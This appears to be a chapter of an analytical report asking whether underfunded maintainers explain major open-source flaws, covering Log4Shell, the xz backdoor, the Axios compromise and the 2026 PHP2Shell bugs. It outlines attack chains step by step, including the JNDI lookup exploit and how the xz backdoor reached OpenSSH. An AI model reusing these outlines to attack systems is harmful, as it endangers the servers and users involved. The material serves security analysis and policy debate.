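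From 2013, some placeholders could use JNDI, the Java Naming and Directory Interface. Java programs use JNDI to fetch a resource by its name, and the resource may be on another computer, such as an LDAP server (a directory in which organisations keep accounts and settings). The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) explains how this became dangerous. The Board was a panel of US officials and industry experts that President Biden had created to study major security incidents, and Log4Shell was its first case. An attack went like this:

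1. The attacker sets up a directory server and types a placeholder containing its address into something that the target program will log, such as a username box.
2. The program passes the text to Log4j, as it would any other username.
3. Log4j finds the placeholder and requests the resource from the attacker's server.
4. The attacker's server supplies program code, and the target program loads and runs it.

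An attacker using Log4Shell did not need an account on the system, and no user had to click on anything. The US standards agency NIST gave the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. Five days after the disclosure, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second.

Almost 7,000 other open-source projects depended on Log4j. GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet* recounts that Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, saw how far it had spread when he went to help his son with Minecraft and found a warning about Log4j on the screen.

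### A feature that a user requested

On 17 July 2013, in *Lookup support for JNDI resources?*, the user Woonsan Ko (2013) suggested the dangerous feature on Log4j's mailing list. Ko wanted a separate log file for each web application, and with JNDI, Log4j could choose the right file without any extra code in the applications. Ralph Goers, who had written the first versions of Log4j 2, replied the same day that this should be easy and invited Ko to send a patch. Ko sent one, and the team reviewed and accepted it on 18 July.

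Ko's public request, *JNDI Lookup plugin support*, asks for lookups "in the configuration", meaning the settings that an operator writes. Outsiders can't normally edit those settings, so the feature would have been much safer if Log4j had used it only there. But Log4j also performed lookups on log messages, which often contain text typed by strangers. A reviewer who looked only at the patch could easily have missed the danger, because it depended on how the rest of the library worked.

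Log4j had several maintainers and belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. In *Responding to and Learning from the Log4Shell Vulnerability*, its president, Nalley (2022), described the foundation to a Senate committee as one of the world's largest open-source organisations. The foundation gives its projects governance, guidance and technical infrastructure, according to the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that pays for the upkeep of open-source software. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Apache had a well-established process for checking, testing and approving code, with clear roles.

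The Log4j maintainers lacked paid time. Goers writes in *Become a sponsor to Ralph Goers* that he has a full-time job as a software architect and works on Log4j in his spare time, usually on the issues that interest him most. Another maintainer, Sicker, writes in *Become a sponsor to Matt Sicker* that the core team consists of a few active volunteers and that no company sponsors them to do the work. iTnews' *Log4j's project sponsorship skyrockets after critical bug exploitation* reports that the maintainers had three sponsors before the flaw became public, and that Goers alone soon had 58, mostly individuals.

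These working conditions fit the prediction about features and review quite well. The maintainers accepted the feature within a day, and its flaw stayed in the code for more than eight years.

The maintainers worked quickly once they knew about Log4Shell. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud reported it on 24 November 2021. The volunteers were reviewing possible fixes by 29 November and added one to the source code on 5 December. On 9 December BoundaryX, a Chinese security firm, posted a partly redacted screenshot of a working attack on the messaging service WeChat, and the maintainers brought the official release forward to 10 December, 16 days after the first report.

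The project's openness probably worked against it, because anyone could see the maintainers' changes before most users could install them. The Board thought BoundaryX might have worked out the attack from a test version published on 6 December, but could not confirm it. Researchers then found more flaws, and the maintainers issued three more releases before the end of the month. Some maintainers lost a lot of sleep, but no known flaw seems to have gone unrepaired for lack of labour.

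### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found

The Board gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have found the flaw in 2013, but that the volunteers who ran the project didn't have the resources for such a review. It added that training in secure coding might have kept them from introducing the flaw at all. These findings are the most direct official support for the second step of the underfunding claim.

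Users did most of the work of responding to Log4Shell. One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, equal to about 16 years of full-time work by one person. The work also delayed repairs to other flaws. Many organisations didn't know which of their systems used Log4j. Software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product, should have helped, but none of the users the Board consulted had managed to find a vulnerable copy that way.

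The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. More than a month after the repair came out, people were still downloading the unpatched version 10,000 times an hour, according to testimony in Security Management's *The Aftermath of Log4Shell*. They could have downloaded the repaired version for free, so the maintainers' lack of funds can't explain those downloads.

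By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it had found less exploitation overall than many experts predicted. It found criminals using the flaw to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. But nobody was collecting complete records, and most victims had no duty to report an attack, so the real number of attacks could be much higher.

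One of the Board's findings makes the third step of the claim harder to defend. The Board wrote that even if somebody had found the flaw before November 2021, users would still have had to go through the same response, because the vulnerable versions were already in their products. On this view, only work done before the feature's release could have prevented the emergency. That may go a little too far, because Log4j became much more popular after 2014, so a discovery in 2015 would have meant fewer products to repair. Still, much of a review's benefit depends on doing it early, when a project may not yet look important enough to fund.

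### Would paid review have caught Log4Shell?

Log4j's maintainers disagreed about whether more funding would have exposed the flaw sooner. About a month after the disclosure, Grobmeier said in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that better funding would not necessarily have caught it. He didn't think the flaw was a simple one, and he wanted more of the companies using Log4j to take part in its development. Sicker wrote that sponsorship for deeper security audits might have uncovered it much earlier. Neither was neutral, since Sicker was asking for sponsors at the time and Grobmeier was defending Apache's way of working. Grobmeier later became one of three maintainers to receive public German funding, and Apache Logging Services' announcement, *Receiving Support from the Sovereign Tech Fund* (2023), acknowledged that many planned improvements would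 not have been feasible without it.

Buying better software tools would probably not have been enough. Apache's president, David Nalley, told the Senate that no automated tool on the market would have caught the flaw before publication, as SC Media's *Apache head* reports. Apache's developers also told the Board that automated testing would not have caught it, but they conceded that an extensive manual audit of the code might have.

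A reviewer of the patch in July 2013 would also have had to foresee an attack that specialists demonstrated publicly only three years later. The earliest public warning on the Board's list is a 2015 talk about the wider danger of Java programs loading objects from untrusted data. In 2016, Alvaro Muñoz and Oleksandr Mirosh showed at the Black Hat security conference how an attacker could run code through JNDI lookups. A very good reviewer might have foreseen this, since fetching code from an address supplied by a stranger is risky. But the Board reached its conclusion in hindsight, already knowing where the flaw was.

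The case for paid review is stronger from 2016 onwards. By then the attack was public, and someone paid to follow security research and check Log4j against it would have had a good chance of making the connection. More research on JNDI attacks came out in 2017 and 2019, but nobody reported the problem to the project. After the disclosure, Muñoz himself reported one of the additional flaws in Log4j. This suggests that the problem was at least partly a lack of attention from people who already had the necessary knowledge.

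Both projects needed this kind of review, and neither had the money for it. Heartbleed is the clearer example, because a missing length check was already a familiar danger when the code was written. A single review of Log4j in 2013 might well have found nothing, so the project would have needed someone to recheck old code as new attacks appeared.

Software written by paid teams also has critical flaws. In March 2026 researchers at the security company Wiz reported one in GitHub, which has a large salaried engineering staff. Anyone with permission to upload code to a project could run commands on GitHub's servers by putting certain characters into the upload options. As in Log4Shell, the software failed to separate users' text from its own instructions. GitHub fixed its main website in less than two hours and found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to daily.dev's *Securing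 the git push pipeline*. In 2021, critical flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software led Britain's cybersecurity agency to change how it issued guidance.

These examples show that neglected volunteers aren't the only people who write dangerous code, but they don't show that money makes no difference. GitHub's speed isn't a fair measure of what pay achieves either, because the company controls its website's servers and could repair them directly. Customers who ran GitHub's software on their own machines still had to install the update themselves, as Log4j's users did.

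A review also looks cheap after a disaster because everyone then knows which project needed it. One government department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, enough time for many reviews. But in the autumn of 2021, Log4j ranked only 252nd among software components by downloads. A funder working down that list would have had to pay for 251 other reviews first, and the reviewer of Log4j might still have missed the flaw.

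## The xz backdoor: an attack through an overworked maintainer

A paid reviewer of OpenSSL or Log4j would have been looking for honest mistakes. In xz, somebody planted the flaw on purpose after becoming one of the two people in charge of reviewing changes.

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files, and its library, liblzma, lets other programs compress files too. Lasse Collin designed the .xz format between 2005 and 2008 with help from others, and it makes files about 30% smaller than the older gzip format does. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora, which combine Linux with thousands of other programs into a complete system, came to rely heavily on xz. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use it. Collin maintained the project largely alone and without pay.

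### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the takeover from public emails and code records. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a harmless patch that added a settings file for text editors. More patches followed, and they look fine in retrospect. Collin first accepted one in February 2022.

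In April "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that one of Jia Tan's patches had still not been accepted, although Collin had already accepted four others. On 19 May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow, said his resources were too limited, and mentioned that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role.

Kumar wrote on 7 June that nothing would progress without a new maintainer. Collin replied the next day that he hadn't lost interest but that his "ability to care has been fairly limited", mainly because of long-term mental health problems. He also reminded the list that xz was an unpaid hobby. Two weeks later Ens expressed sympathy for Collin's illness, then used it as an argument for handing over part of the project. By 29 June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

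Jia Tan gained control of the project gradually. By the end of 2022 they could change the shared code directly. Collin published his last release before the attack in January 2023, and Jia Tan published their first in March. That month Jia Tan also became a contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs by feeding them malformed data.

In June 2023 "Hans Jansen" sent patches that made one calculation faster. They used ifunc, which lets a library choose between several versions of a function when a program starts. Jia Tan then asked Google's OSS-Fuzz team to switch ifunc off during testing. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), a bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a recognised maintainer of xz. The OSS-Fuzz team soon approved it, in effect relying on Collin's trust in Jia Tan.

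### How the backdoor reached the login service

Administrators usually log in to distant Linux servers through OpenSSH, which doesn't use xz. But Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify OpenSSH so that it can tell systemd, the program that starts and stops services, when it is ready. The library they used for this message also loaded liblzma. Code in a compression tool could therefore run inside the login service, and the attacker used that route as follows:

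1. On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the hidden program to the xz source code, disguised as compressed test files.
2. The next day Jia Tan published version 5.6.0. The release archive contained an altered build script that was missing from the public source history.
3. When a distribution built its own package from this archive, the script extracted the hidden program and inserted it into liblzma.
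4. When the login service started, ifunc let the hidden program run early enough to take the place of a function that checks login keys.
5. Anyone who held the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

The source history contained a few unreadable test files and nothing that activated them. Compression projects often keep such files, some of them damaged on purpose, to check that the software can handle them. According to notes in the xz test folder written long before Jia Tan arrived, many of the files had no source that was easier to read. The extra script in the release archive didn't stand out either, because C programmers routinely add build files to these archives. The script also took effect only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat-style package on a common type of processor, which made the backdoor harder for investigators to reproduce.

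### How Freund found it

The backdoor had faults, and on 4 March 2024 Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, started reporting problems with the new xz on Red Hat systems. Jia Tan published a misleading explanation, quietly changed the test files, and released version 5.6.1 on 9 March. Meanwhile the systemd developers, who wanted to reduce dependencies, had accepted a change that stopped their library from loading liblzma automatically. The change would have closed the attacker's route once distributions adopted it. Jansen reappeared on 25 March to urge Debian to update to 5.6.1, and Debian did so two days later.

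Andres Freund, who works on the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on his Debian system were using too much processor time. He timed a failed login at 0.3 seconds with the old library and 0.8 seconds with the new one (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He had also seen Valgrind errors. He first suspected Debian's package, then found that the fault came from xz itself. He warned the distributions privately on 28 March and the public the next day.

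By then the infected versions had reached mostly test editions, such as the Fedora 40 beta. Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that the attacker had used the backdoor. Corbet, who reports on Linux development, pointed out that many distribution developers would have been running the new code on their own machines, so the attacker might already have got what they wanted. Debian stopped building packages while it reinstalled its build machines.

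### Why free help made things worse

A shortage of labour let this flaw in, but unusually, the attacker supplied the missing labour. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, went through the project's history and found that only eight of Jia Tan's changes were malicious. Most of the rest were to documentation and translations. Jia Tan also answered users' questions, published releases and reviewed other people's code reasonably well.

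By most outward signs, xz was healthier in 2023 than in 2021. Its maintainers were answering users and merging patches, and there were two of them instead of one. A funder looking for neglected projects might have ruled it out.

Collin lacked help he had good reason to trust. Good patches show that a contributor is competent, and a long series of them shows patience, but they don't reveal the contributor's intentions. Checking every change closely would have used up the attention Collin was trying to save, which is the limit Eghbal describes. Honest volunteers are also hardest to find for the dullest work. The main development of xz was more or less done by 2021, and the blog bentsukun.ch (2024) repeats the observation that maintaining a stable project is very boring. An attacker who wants access can put up with boredom, so a generous offer of help to a project like this deserves more suspicion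 than the same offer to an exciting new one.

Przymus and Durieux think the attacker chose xz because it offered a way into OpenSSH and because it was a quiet project with one developer and about ten active members in its chat channel. This fits the prediction that attackers favour widely used projects whose maintainers have little time.

### Would a salary have stopped it?

Collin's emails are the best evidence that money would have helped. The complaints had some force because they were partly true, and he admitted that many messages were waiting for replies. If he had been paid to work on xz full time, he could have cleared some of the backlog and needed a stranger's help less. Lins and colleagues add that maintainers under less stress are less likely to hand security-critical tasks to people they can't fully trust, and that financially secure maintainers cost more to bribe. In *Backdoor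 in XZ Utils That Almost Happened*, the security writer Bruce Schneier blames companies that use free code without supporting it, and wants governments to make them contribute. Optimized by Otto's *Heartbleed and XZ backdoor learnings* goes further, attributing both failures to the same root cause and proposing the same cure, baseline funding for maintenance.

OpenSSL and xz had different problems. OpenSSL needed more hours from people it already trusted. The xz attacker gained an overworked maintainer's trust by contributing extra hours, then used that trust to insert the backdoor.

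Pay might also have made little difference to Collin himself. He gave his health as the main reason for his limited capacity. A salary would not have improved his health, although it might have let him drop other work. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, commenting on Schneier's essay, noted that Collin seemed quite happy to be offered help. Bortzmeyer added that many developers don't want to be paid, because of the reports and instructions that come with the money.

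Tidelift pays maintainers on behalf of its customers. In Sonar's *xz utils hack*, Tidelift's staff admit that even daily contact with Collin and a monthly cheque could not have guaranteed preventing the attack, although the company had an incentive to claim otherwise. They also explain that its scheme would not have covered him, because it didn't include software written in C, as the main version of xz is.

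Money for maintenance can also go to an impostor. Before the spring of 2022 a grant to xz would have gone to Collin, but a year later some or all of it could have gone to Jia Tan, who was publishing the releases and doing much of the routine work. Jia Tan also appeared to fit Tidelift's policy of paying known people who already maintain a project.

An employer would at least have asked for a legal name and a bank account, which might have deterred someone known only by an email address. But Lins and colleagues warn that attackers can steal identities, or bribe or threaten people into lending theirs. They call the protection from employment contracts "rather weak", because a careful attacker makes sure each harmful act could pass for an honest mistake.

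A salary for Collin in 2021 would probably have made this approach harder, but a grant to "the maintainers of xz" in 2023 could have made it easier, because the attacker was by then one of the maintainers.

### Would more checking have stopped it?

xz already had a second maintainer in early 2024, so paying for one is a weaker remedy than it sounds. That second maintainer was Collin, who was still working on the code when Jia Tan added the backdoor. The records list Collin as the committer of a 28 February change in which a small typo disabled one of the xz command's security features, and Cox thinks he probably just missed the typo. A new reviewer with more time might have asked why no test used the new test files. But reading the shared source code would not have revealed a script that existed only in the release archive.

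An organisation may be better than one tired maintainer at refusing a stranger. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) reports that the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects, received a similar series of emails. The senders asked to become maintainers of a popular project to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities", and the foundation gave them no access. Ginn and Arasaratnam, who ran the two foundations, call well-supported maintainers the main deterrent to such attacks. This request was fairly easy to refuse, though, because the senders had done very little for the project, while Jia Tan had done useful work on xz for months before gaining any control over it.

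Independent checks on releases would have addressed the attack more directly. If distributions had built xz from the public source history, the trigger would never have reached them. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms that the malicious test files are harmless without the trigger. Few distributions built packages from the source history. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and found that only 10 used archives that a code-hosting site generates directly from the source history. They couldn't work out where the code for nine others came from.

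Comparing each archive with the source history would have been less reliable, because many legitimate archives differ from it and someone has to read the differences. "Reproducible builds", which let outsiders confirm that a finished program matches its source, would have failed if they had started from the infected archive. An attacker who knew about the checks could have put the trigger in the source history instead, but it would then have been in plain view, where a reviewer had some chance of spotting it. These checks also don't require anyone to judge a maintainer's character, and funders can pay for the engineering involved.

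Debian's review was limited. Corbet noted that nobody there regularly maintained the xz package, and that people who normally worked on other things updated it occasionally. When Jansen asked for version 5.6.1, one Debian contributor objected to such a large change and asked whether the package's listed maintainer was still active. The security company Kaspersky reported in the Securelist article *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* that another probable fake account replied within a day, saying that the listed maintainer hadn't uploaded anything in five years and that fixing the bug mattered more than a policy debate.

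Paid staff did not catch the backdoor in time either. Jia Tan lobbied a Red Hat employee to put the new version into Fedora, and it went into the test editions. Red Hat's testers saw the Valgrind errors more than three weeks before Freund's warning, but the errors looked like an ordinary bug, and a seemingly helpful maintainer had a fix ready. The distributions could have avoided the danger more simply by not adding xz to OpenSSH, the login service. Arch Linux and Gentoo had left OpenSSH unmodified, so the backdoor could not get into their versions.

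### Who was behind it

Collin has confirmed that the person using Jia Tan's account created and signed both infected releases. Freund considered whether someone had broken into that person's computer, but thought it less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists for weeks.

The evidence that the complainers were fake is strong but indirect. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who found that many of their email addresses appeared nowhere else online, even in stolen databases. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that the Proton email accounts had encryption keys created on the day of their first message or a few days earlier. Users can replace their keys, so an account may be older than its key. Przymus and Durieux found no direct link between the accounts.

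Securelist sets out three possibilities: a small team ran the operation, one person used all the identities involved, or Jia Tan was a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024. The malicious changes came at unusual hours for Jia Tan, which could mean that a second person was using the account or only that the attacker was in a hurry.

Schneier calls it a "widely held assumption" that a major state was responsible, given the years of work and the quality of the code. The security researcher known as the Grugq suspects Russia's foreign intelligence service. Rhea Karty and Simon Henniger studied the timestamps and concluded that Jia Tan had faked a time zone and was probably two or three hours ahead of Greenwich, which would fit much of eastern Europe and the Middle East. None of this identifies a government, and a systems administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation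 told The Intercept soon after the discovery that nothing yet showed whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer had done it.

Whether the attacker was a lone individual or an intelligence service affects how well funding could protect such projects. A lone attacker might have given up on a project with a rested maintainer and a careful colleague. An intelligence service could have waited, or tried one of the hundreds of similar libraries. In Varian's model, an attacker who stands to gain enough relative to the effort required keeps attacking however hard the defender works.

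### Later attacks through maintainers

Attackers in 2026 found quicker ways to use a maintainer's authority. Axios is a JavaScript library with more than 40 million downloads a week. In March, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. According to Saayman's account, reproduced in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), the attackers set up a convincing Slack workspace with fake colleagues and invited Saayman to a video meeting. A message in the meeting claimed that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. The "update" gave the attackers control of the computer, which let them publish Axios.

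They released two infected versions on 31 March. An automated scanner spotted the first within about six minutes, according to Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack*, and npm, the registry that distributes the library, removed both in under three hours. The evidence about who was responsible is firmer than any published about xz. Google traced the attack to a North Korean group that steals for money, because the malware developed from a tool the group had used before and some of the servers matched.

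Axios already had some of the protections that people proposed after xz. It had an automatic, signed process for building releases, but the attackers bypassed it by publishing straight to npm, as Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026) reports. It also had a second maintainer, who responded first. Datadog Security Labs found that this maintainer had fewer permissions than the stolen account, so could not lock the attackers out or stop them from undoing repairs.

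Giving a second maintainer full rights would have helped Axios, but Jia Tan spent a year obtaining those same rights at xz. Projects could avoid part of this dilemma by requiring two people to approve a release and letting either one block it. With that rule, a stolen account would not have been enough to publish anything at Axios. The rule might not have stopped the xz backdoor, because Collin might well have approved Jia Tan's archive.

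The Rust programming language's team warned in September 2026 of a campaign against its members and the owners of popular Rust packages. In *Be alert*, Harvey (2026) describes video calls about a job, project or contract in which the caller persuades the target to install something or run a command. In *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls*, Kovacs (2026) notes that the methods match those used by North Korea, but that it is unclear whether these attacks belong to earlier campaigns against Rust. Steady pay might make such offers a little less tempting, since the bait is often paid work, but it would not protect a maintainer who simply believes the caller.

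Projects run by companies are exposed in the same way. In an attack reported in October 2026, someone took over a developer's GitHub account and replaced the release files of one of the cloud company OVHcloud's command-line tools with a program that steals passwords and other secrets. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* that researchers traced the break-in to March of that year.

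## The 2026 PHP flaws: a known problem left unrepaired

The maintainers of OpenSSL and Log4j, and Lasse Collin at xz, learned of the flaws in their software from outsiders. PHP's developers saw the first signs of one of their flaws in 2024, during work that public money had made possible, but did not release a fix until October 2026.

### What PHP does and what went wrong

PHP is a programming language from 1995 that runs on web servers, where it assembles pages and sends them to visitors' browsers. CNBC's *Government websites in Europe and elsewhere go dark* (2026) cites the web tracker W3Techs, which finds PHP on roughly 75% of the websites whose programming language it can identify. Quintin (2026) gives a figure of nearly 70% in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*. WordPress, which is written in PHP, runs about 43% of all websites.

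The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. One involved PHP's memory limit, which caps the memory the server may use to answer a single request. If a request reached the cap at the wrong moment, PHP stopped with one of its internal lists half built. AndrewMohawk (2026) explains in *Picking apart PHP2Shell* that PHP had already marked the unfinished entry as ready. When PHP cleaned up after the failed request, it therefore treated whatever was in that part of memory as real data. On one common type of server, an attacker could trigger this without logging in and before any of the website's own code ran.

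The other flaw arose because a single PHP process answers many requests in turn. After a fatal error, the process could keep the address of memory from a finished request and use that memory again while answering a later one. With either flaw, an attacker who controlled the memory's contents might be able to run commands on the server.

According to Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, the researcher Stefan Esser reported a similar flaw involving the memory limit in 2004 and thought it too dangerous to publish his working attack.

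AndrewMohawk could trigger each of the new flaws separately. But running commands also required knowing exact memory addresses, which vary with the build of PHP, the processor and the server's setup, so an attack that worked on one server would often fail on another.

### From first signs to a repair

In 2024 the Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's first external security audit in years. The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that raises money for the language and pays developers to work on it, secured the funding, and the security firm Quarkslab did the audit. A developer under contract to the Foundation noticed the first signs of the memory-limit flaw while fixing a different problem that Quarkslab had reported. Someone worked out in theory how an attacker might use the flaw, but nobody found a practical way to do it, and more clearly dangerous problems took priority.

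The PHP security team designed several repairs, each with a serious drawback. One would have broken existing PHP programs. Another would have given attackers a new way to knock websites offline. A third would have required changes to extensions, add-ons that other people maintain. Constantin (2026) writes in *A structural failure* that there are thousands of these extensions. The team decided by consensus, and its members feared choosing badly. The few developers who knew this part of PHP well enough had many other duties. The PHP Foundation writes that work on the repair stalled and restarted repeatedly over months, and calls the delay "a structural failure".

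Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that officials "took no action" in 2024. The Foundation's own account is milder, saying that the team worked on several repairs but could not choose between them. The Foundation has an obvious interest in this version, but it also admits to much that is embarrassing.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began another audit, under an OpenAI programme for open-source projects. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same root cause as the 2024 problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August. From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends, and the project released the repair ten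 weeks after Calif's report.

The researchers relied heavily on AI. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) quotes Wiz as saying that the attack was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI models made it much easier. Wiz was advertising its own work, but people had known about the underlying problem for two years without finding a practical attack, which supports its claim. If Wiz is right, giving the flaw a low priority in 2024 was defensible, but that decision became harder to defend as AI models improved. A project that postpones a repair because no attack is known now has to keep checking whether that is still true.

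### The leak and the shutdowns

The developers had planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October. On Tuesday afternoon the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online, along with a false severity score of 10. That evening Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies spread before it deleted the video. Daubois, a member of the PHP security team, recounts in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) that the security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed the flaws. The project brought the release forward to Wednesday but did not publish immediately, because the organisations that distribute PHP were still preparing their packages.

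Chainguard, one of those organisations, didn't wait and published software containing the repair early on Wednesday. It had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. The Foundation complained that attackers could study the repair while all other users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about this.

The EU's cybersecurity agency advised organisations that could not update in time to take their websites offline. Many did, including some that had seen no attacks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws*, lists the main closures:

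- **Netherlands:** the national cybersecurity agency, the main government portal, the Port of Rotterdam, numerous hospitals and the five largest political parties.
- **Finland:** the government's public web services.
- **Denmark:** several municipal services, including the national platform that schools use to communicate.
- **Germany, France and Belgium:** several federal websites in Germany, the sites of local prefectures in France and the foreign ministry's sites in Belgium.

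Xinhua's *Critical PHP flaws prompt shutdowns of government websites across Europe* (2026) reports that Oxford City Council's website was also taken offline as a precaution. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took some of its systems offline until it could patch them. The leak caused much of this disruption because it made the flaws public when website operators had no official fix.

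Confirmed break-ins were rare at first. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026).

A week later, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, according to Greig (2026) in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. Another company, Dream, found 24 compromised firewalls, two of which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The attackers had adapted their method to one vendor's firewall and combined it with a separate Linux flaw to gain full control. Dream suspects a Chinese group because of the language and tools the attackers used, but this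 evidence is suggestive, not proof.

Most of the firewall attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, after PHP's developers had released the repair. The owner of a product such as a firewall may not know that it contains PHP. Other systems could not get the official repair because they ran PHP 8.1 or older, which the project no longer supports. An expert quoted in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) estimated that roughly half of all PHP websites run these versions.

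If the team had agreed on a repair for the memory-limit flaw in 2025, regularly updated websites would probably have received it as a routine update before anyone had a working attack. Some versions that have since lost support might have received it too. Websites that nobody has updated for years would still have been exposed. The developers would also still have had to repair the second flaw, because the Foundation reports early signs only of the first.

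### The Foundation's staff and income

Reuters' *PHP foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee, executive director Elizabeth Barron, and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Its board members are unpaid. Barron called PHP "incredibly underfunded", given how much companies and governments rely on it.

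The PHP Foundation's page on the fundraising site Open Collective shows what each large donor has given in total, though not a yearly budget. By 23 October 2026 the largest donors were these:

| Donor | Total given | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com | $762,500 | December 2021 |
| JetBrains, which sells programming tools | $476,670 | November 2021 |
| Sovereign Tech Fund | $214,115 | February 2024 |
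| Linux Foundation | $183,500 | June 2026 |
| Private Packagist, which serves PHP developers | $90,000 | November 2021 |

The ten largest organisational donors had given a total of about $2.05 million in almost five years, or a little over $400,000 a year. Automattic, whose main product runs on PHP, and JetBrains contributed 60% of that. Most of the businesses and public bodies that went offline in October do not appear among the large donors. This fits the prediction that funding depends more on the largest individual stakes in a project than on its number of users.

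Two of the larger new gifts in October were $50,000 from a donor listed as "The Chainguard Team" and $12,000 from an individual. The page doesn't give exact dates, so the Chainguard money may have arrived before or after the dispute over the early release. After Heartbleed, companies pledged more than $3 million within weeks. Two days after the PHP release was too early for a fair comparison, but PHP Architect was still asking companies to contribute in its podcast episode of 25 November, *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*.

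### Paying for discovery and paying for repair

Quintin, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the crisis a perfect example of why open-source projects need more money and people. He writes that PHP depends on a few volunteers working in their free time. He leaves out the paid developers, one of whom found the first signs of the memory-limit flaw.

Funding worked well at two points. It paid for the audit and for the developer who followed it up, and in 2026 it allowed several people to set aside their other work and finish the repair. In between, the project knew about a possible danger and had several ways to remove it, but could not settle on one. The Foundation names two causes, a lack of resources and a poor way of making decisions. The second is more convincing because admitting it goes against the Foundation's interest, while the first supports its appeal for donations.

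A consensus rule can block a repair even when most of the team supports it. If each member of a five-person team independently has an 80% chance of accepting a repair, all five will accept it only 33% of the time, but at least three will accept it 94% of the time. With ten members, the chance of unanimous agreement falls to 11%. Real colleagues discuss objections and change their minds, so they would agree more often than this. Still, hiring more people without changing the rule could have made agreement harder.

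The team's caution was understandable, because a repair that broke thousands of websites would have brought immediate complaints, whereas leaving a theoretical flaw alone did no visible harm. The security team also runs separately from the Foundation, so the organisation with the money did not make the decision. The team has since begun moving to majority votes, and the Foundation says that a repair stuck on difficult trade-offs would now reach its leaders much sooner. Both changes are cheap, but neither will produce more developers who know PHP's internals.

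It is hard to tell which shortage mattered most. In the summer of 2026 the team gained proof of how serious the flaw was, and by then the Foundation had also hired more people for security work. The proof probably mattered most, because the repair became the top priority on the day Calif's report arrived, but proof alone would not have freed anyone to work on the repair full time.

Finding flaws is also much easier to scale up than repairing them. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same root cause within two weeks, and none of them was responsible for keeping millions of websites working. Only a few developers could safely change PHP's memory management. Funding more audits at a project like this may mainly lengthen the list of known problems, unless the grant also pays for repairs and somebody has the authority to decide which ones to make.

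### The load of AI-assisted reports

AI has made flaws even easier to find. Between July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVEs and closed about seven times as many reports that led to none, roughly one a day. Daubois explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that AI tools have made reports much easier to write but no easier to check. When someone submits a model's raw output about a crash the team cannot reproduce, ruling it out takes as long as confirming a real bug. The team still had a backlog in October.

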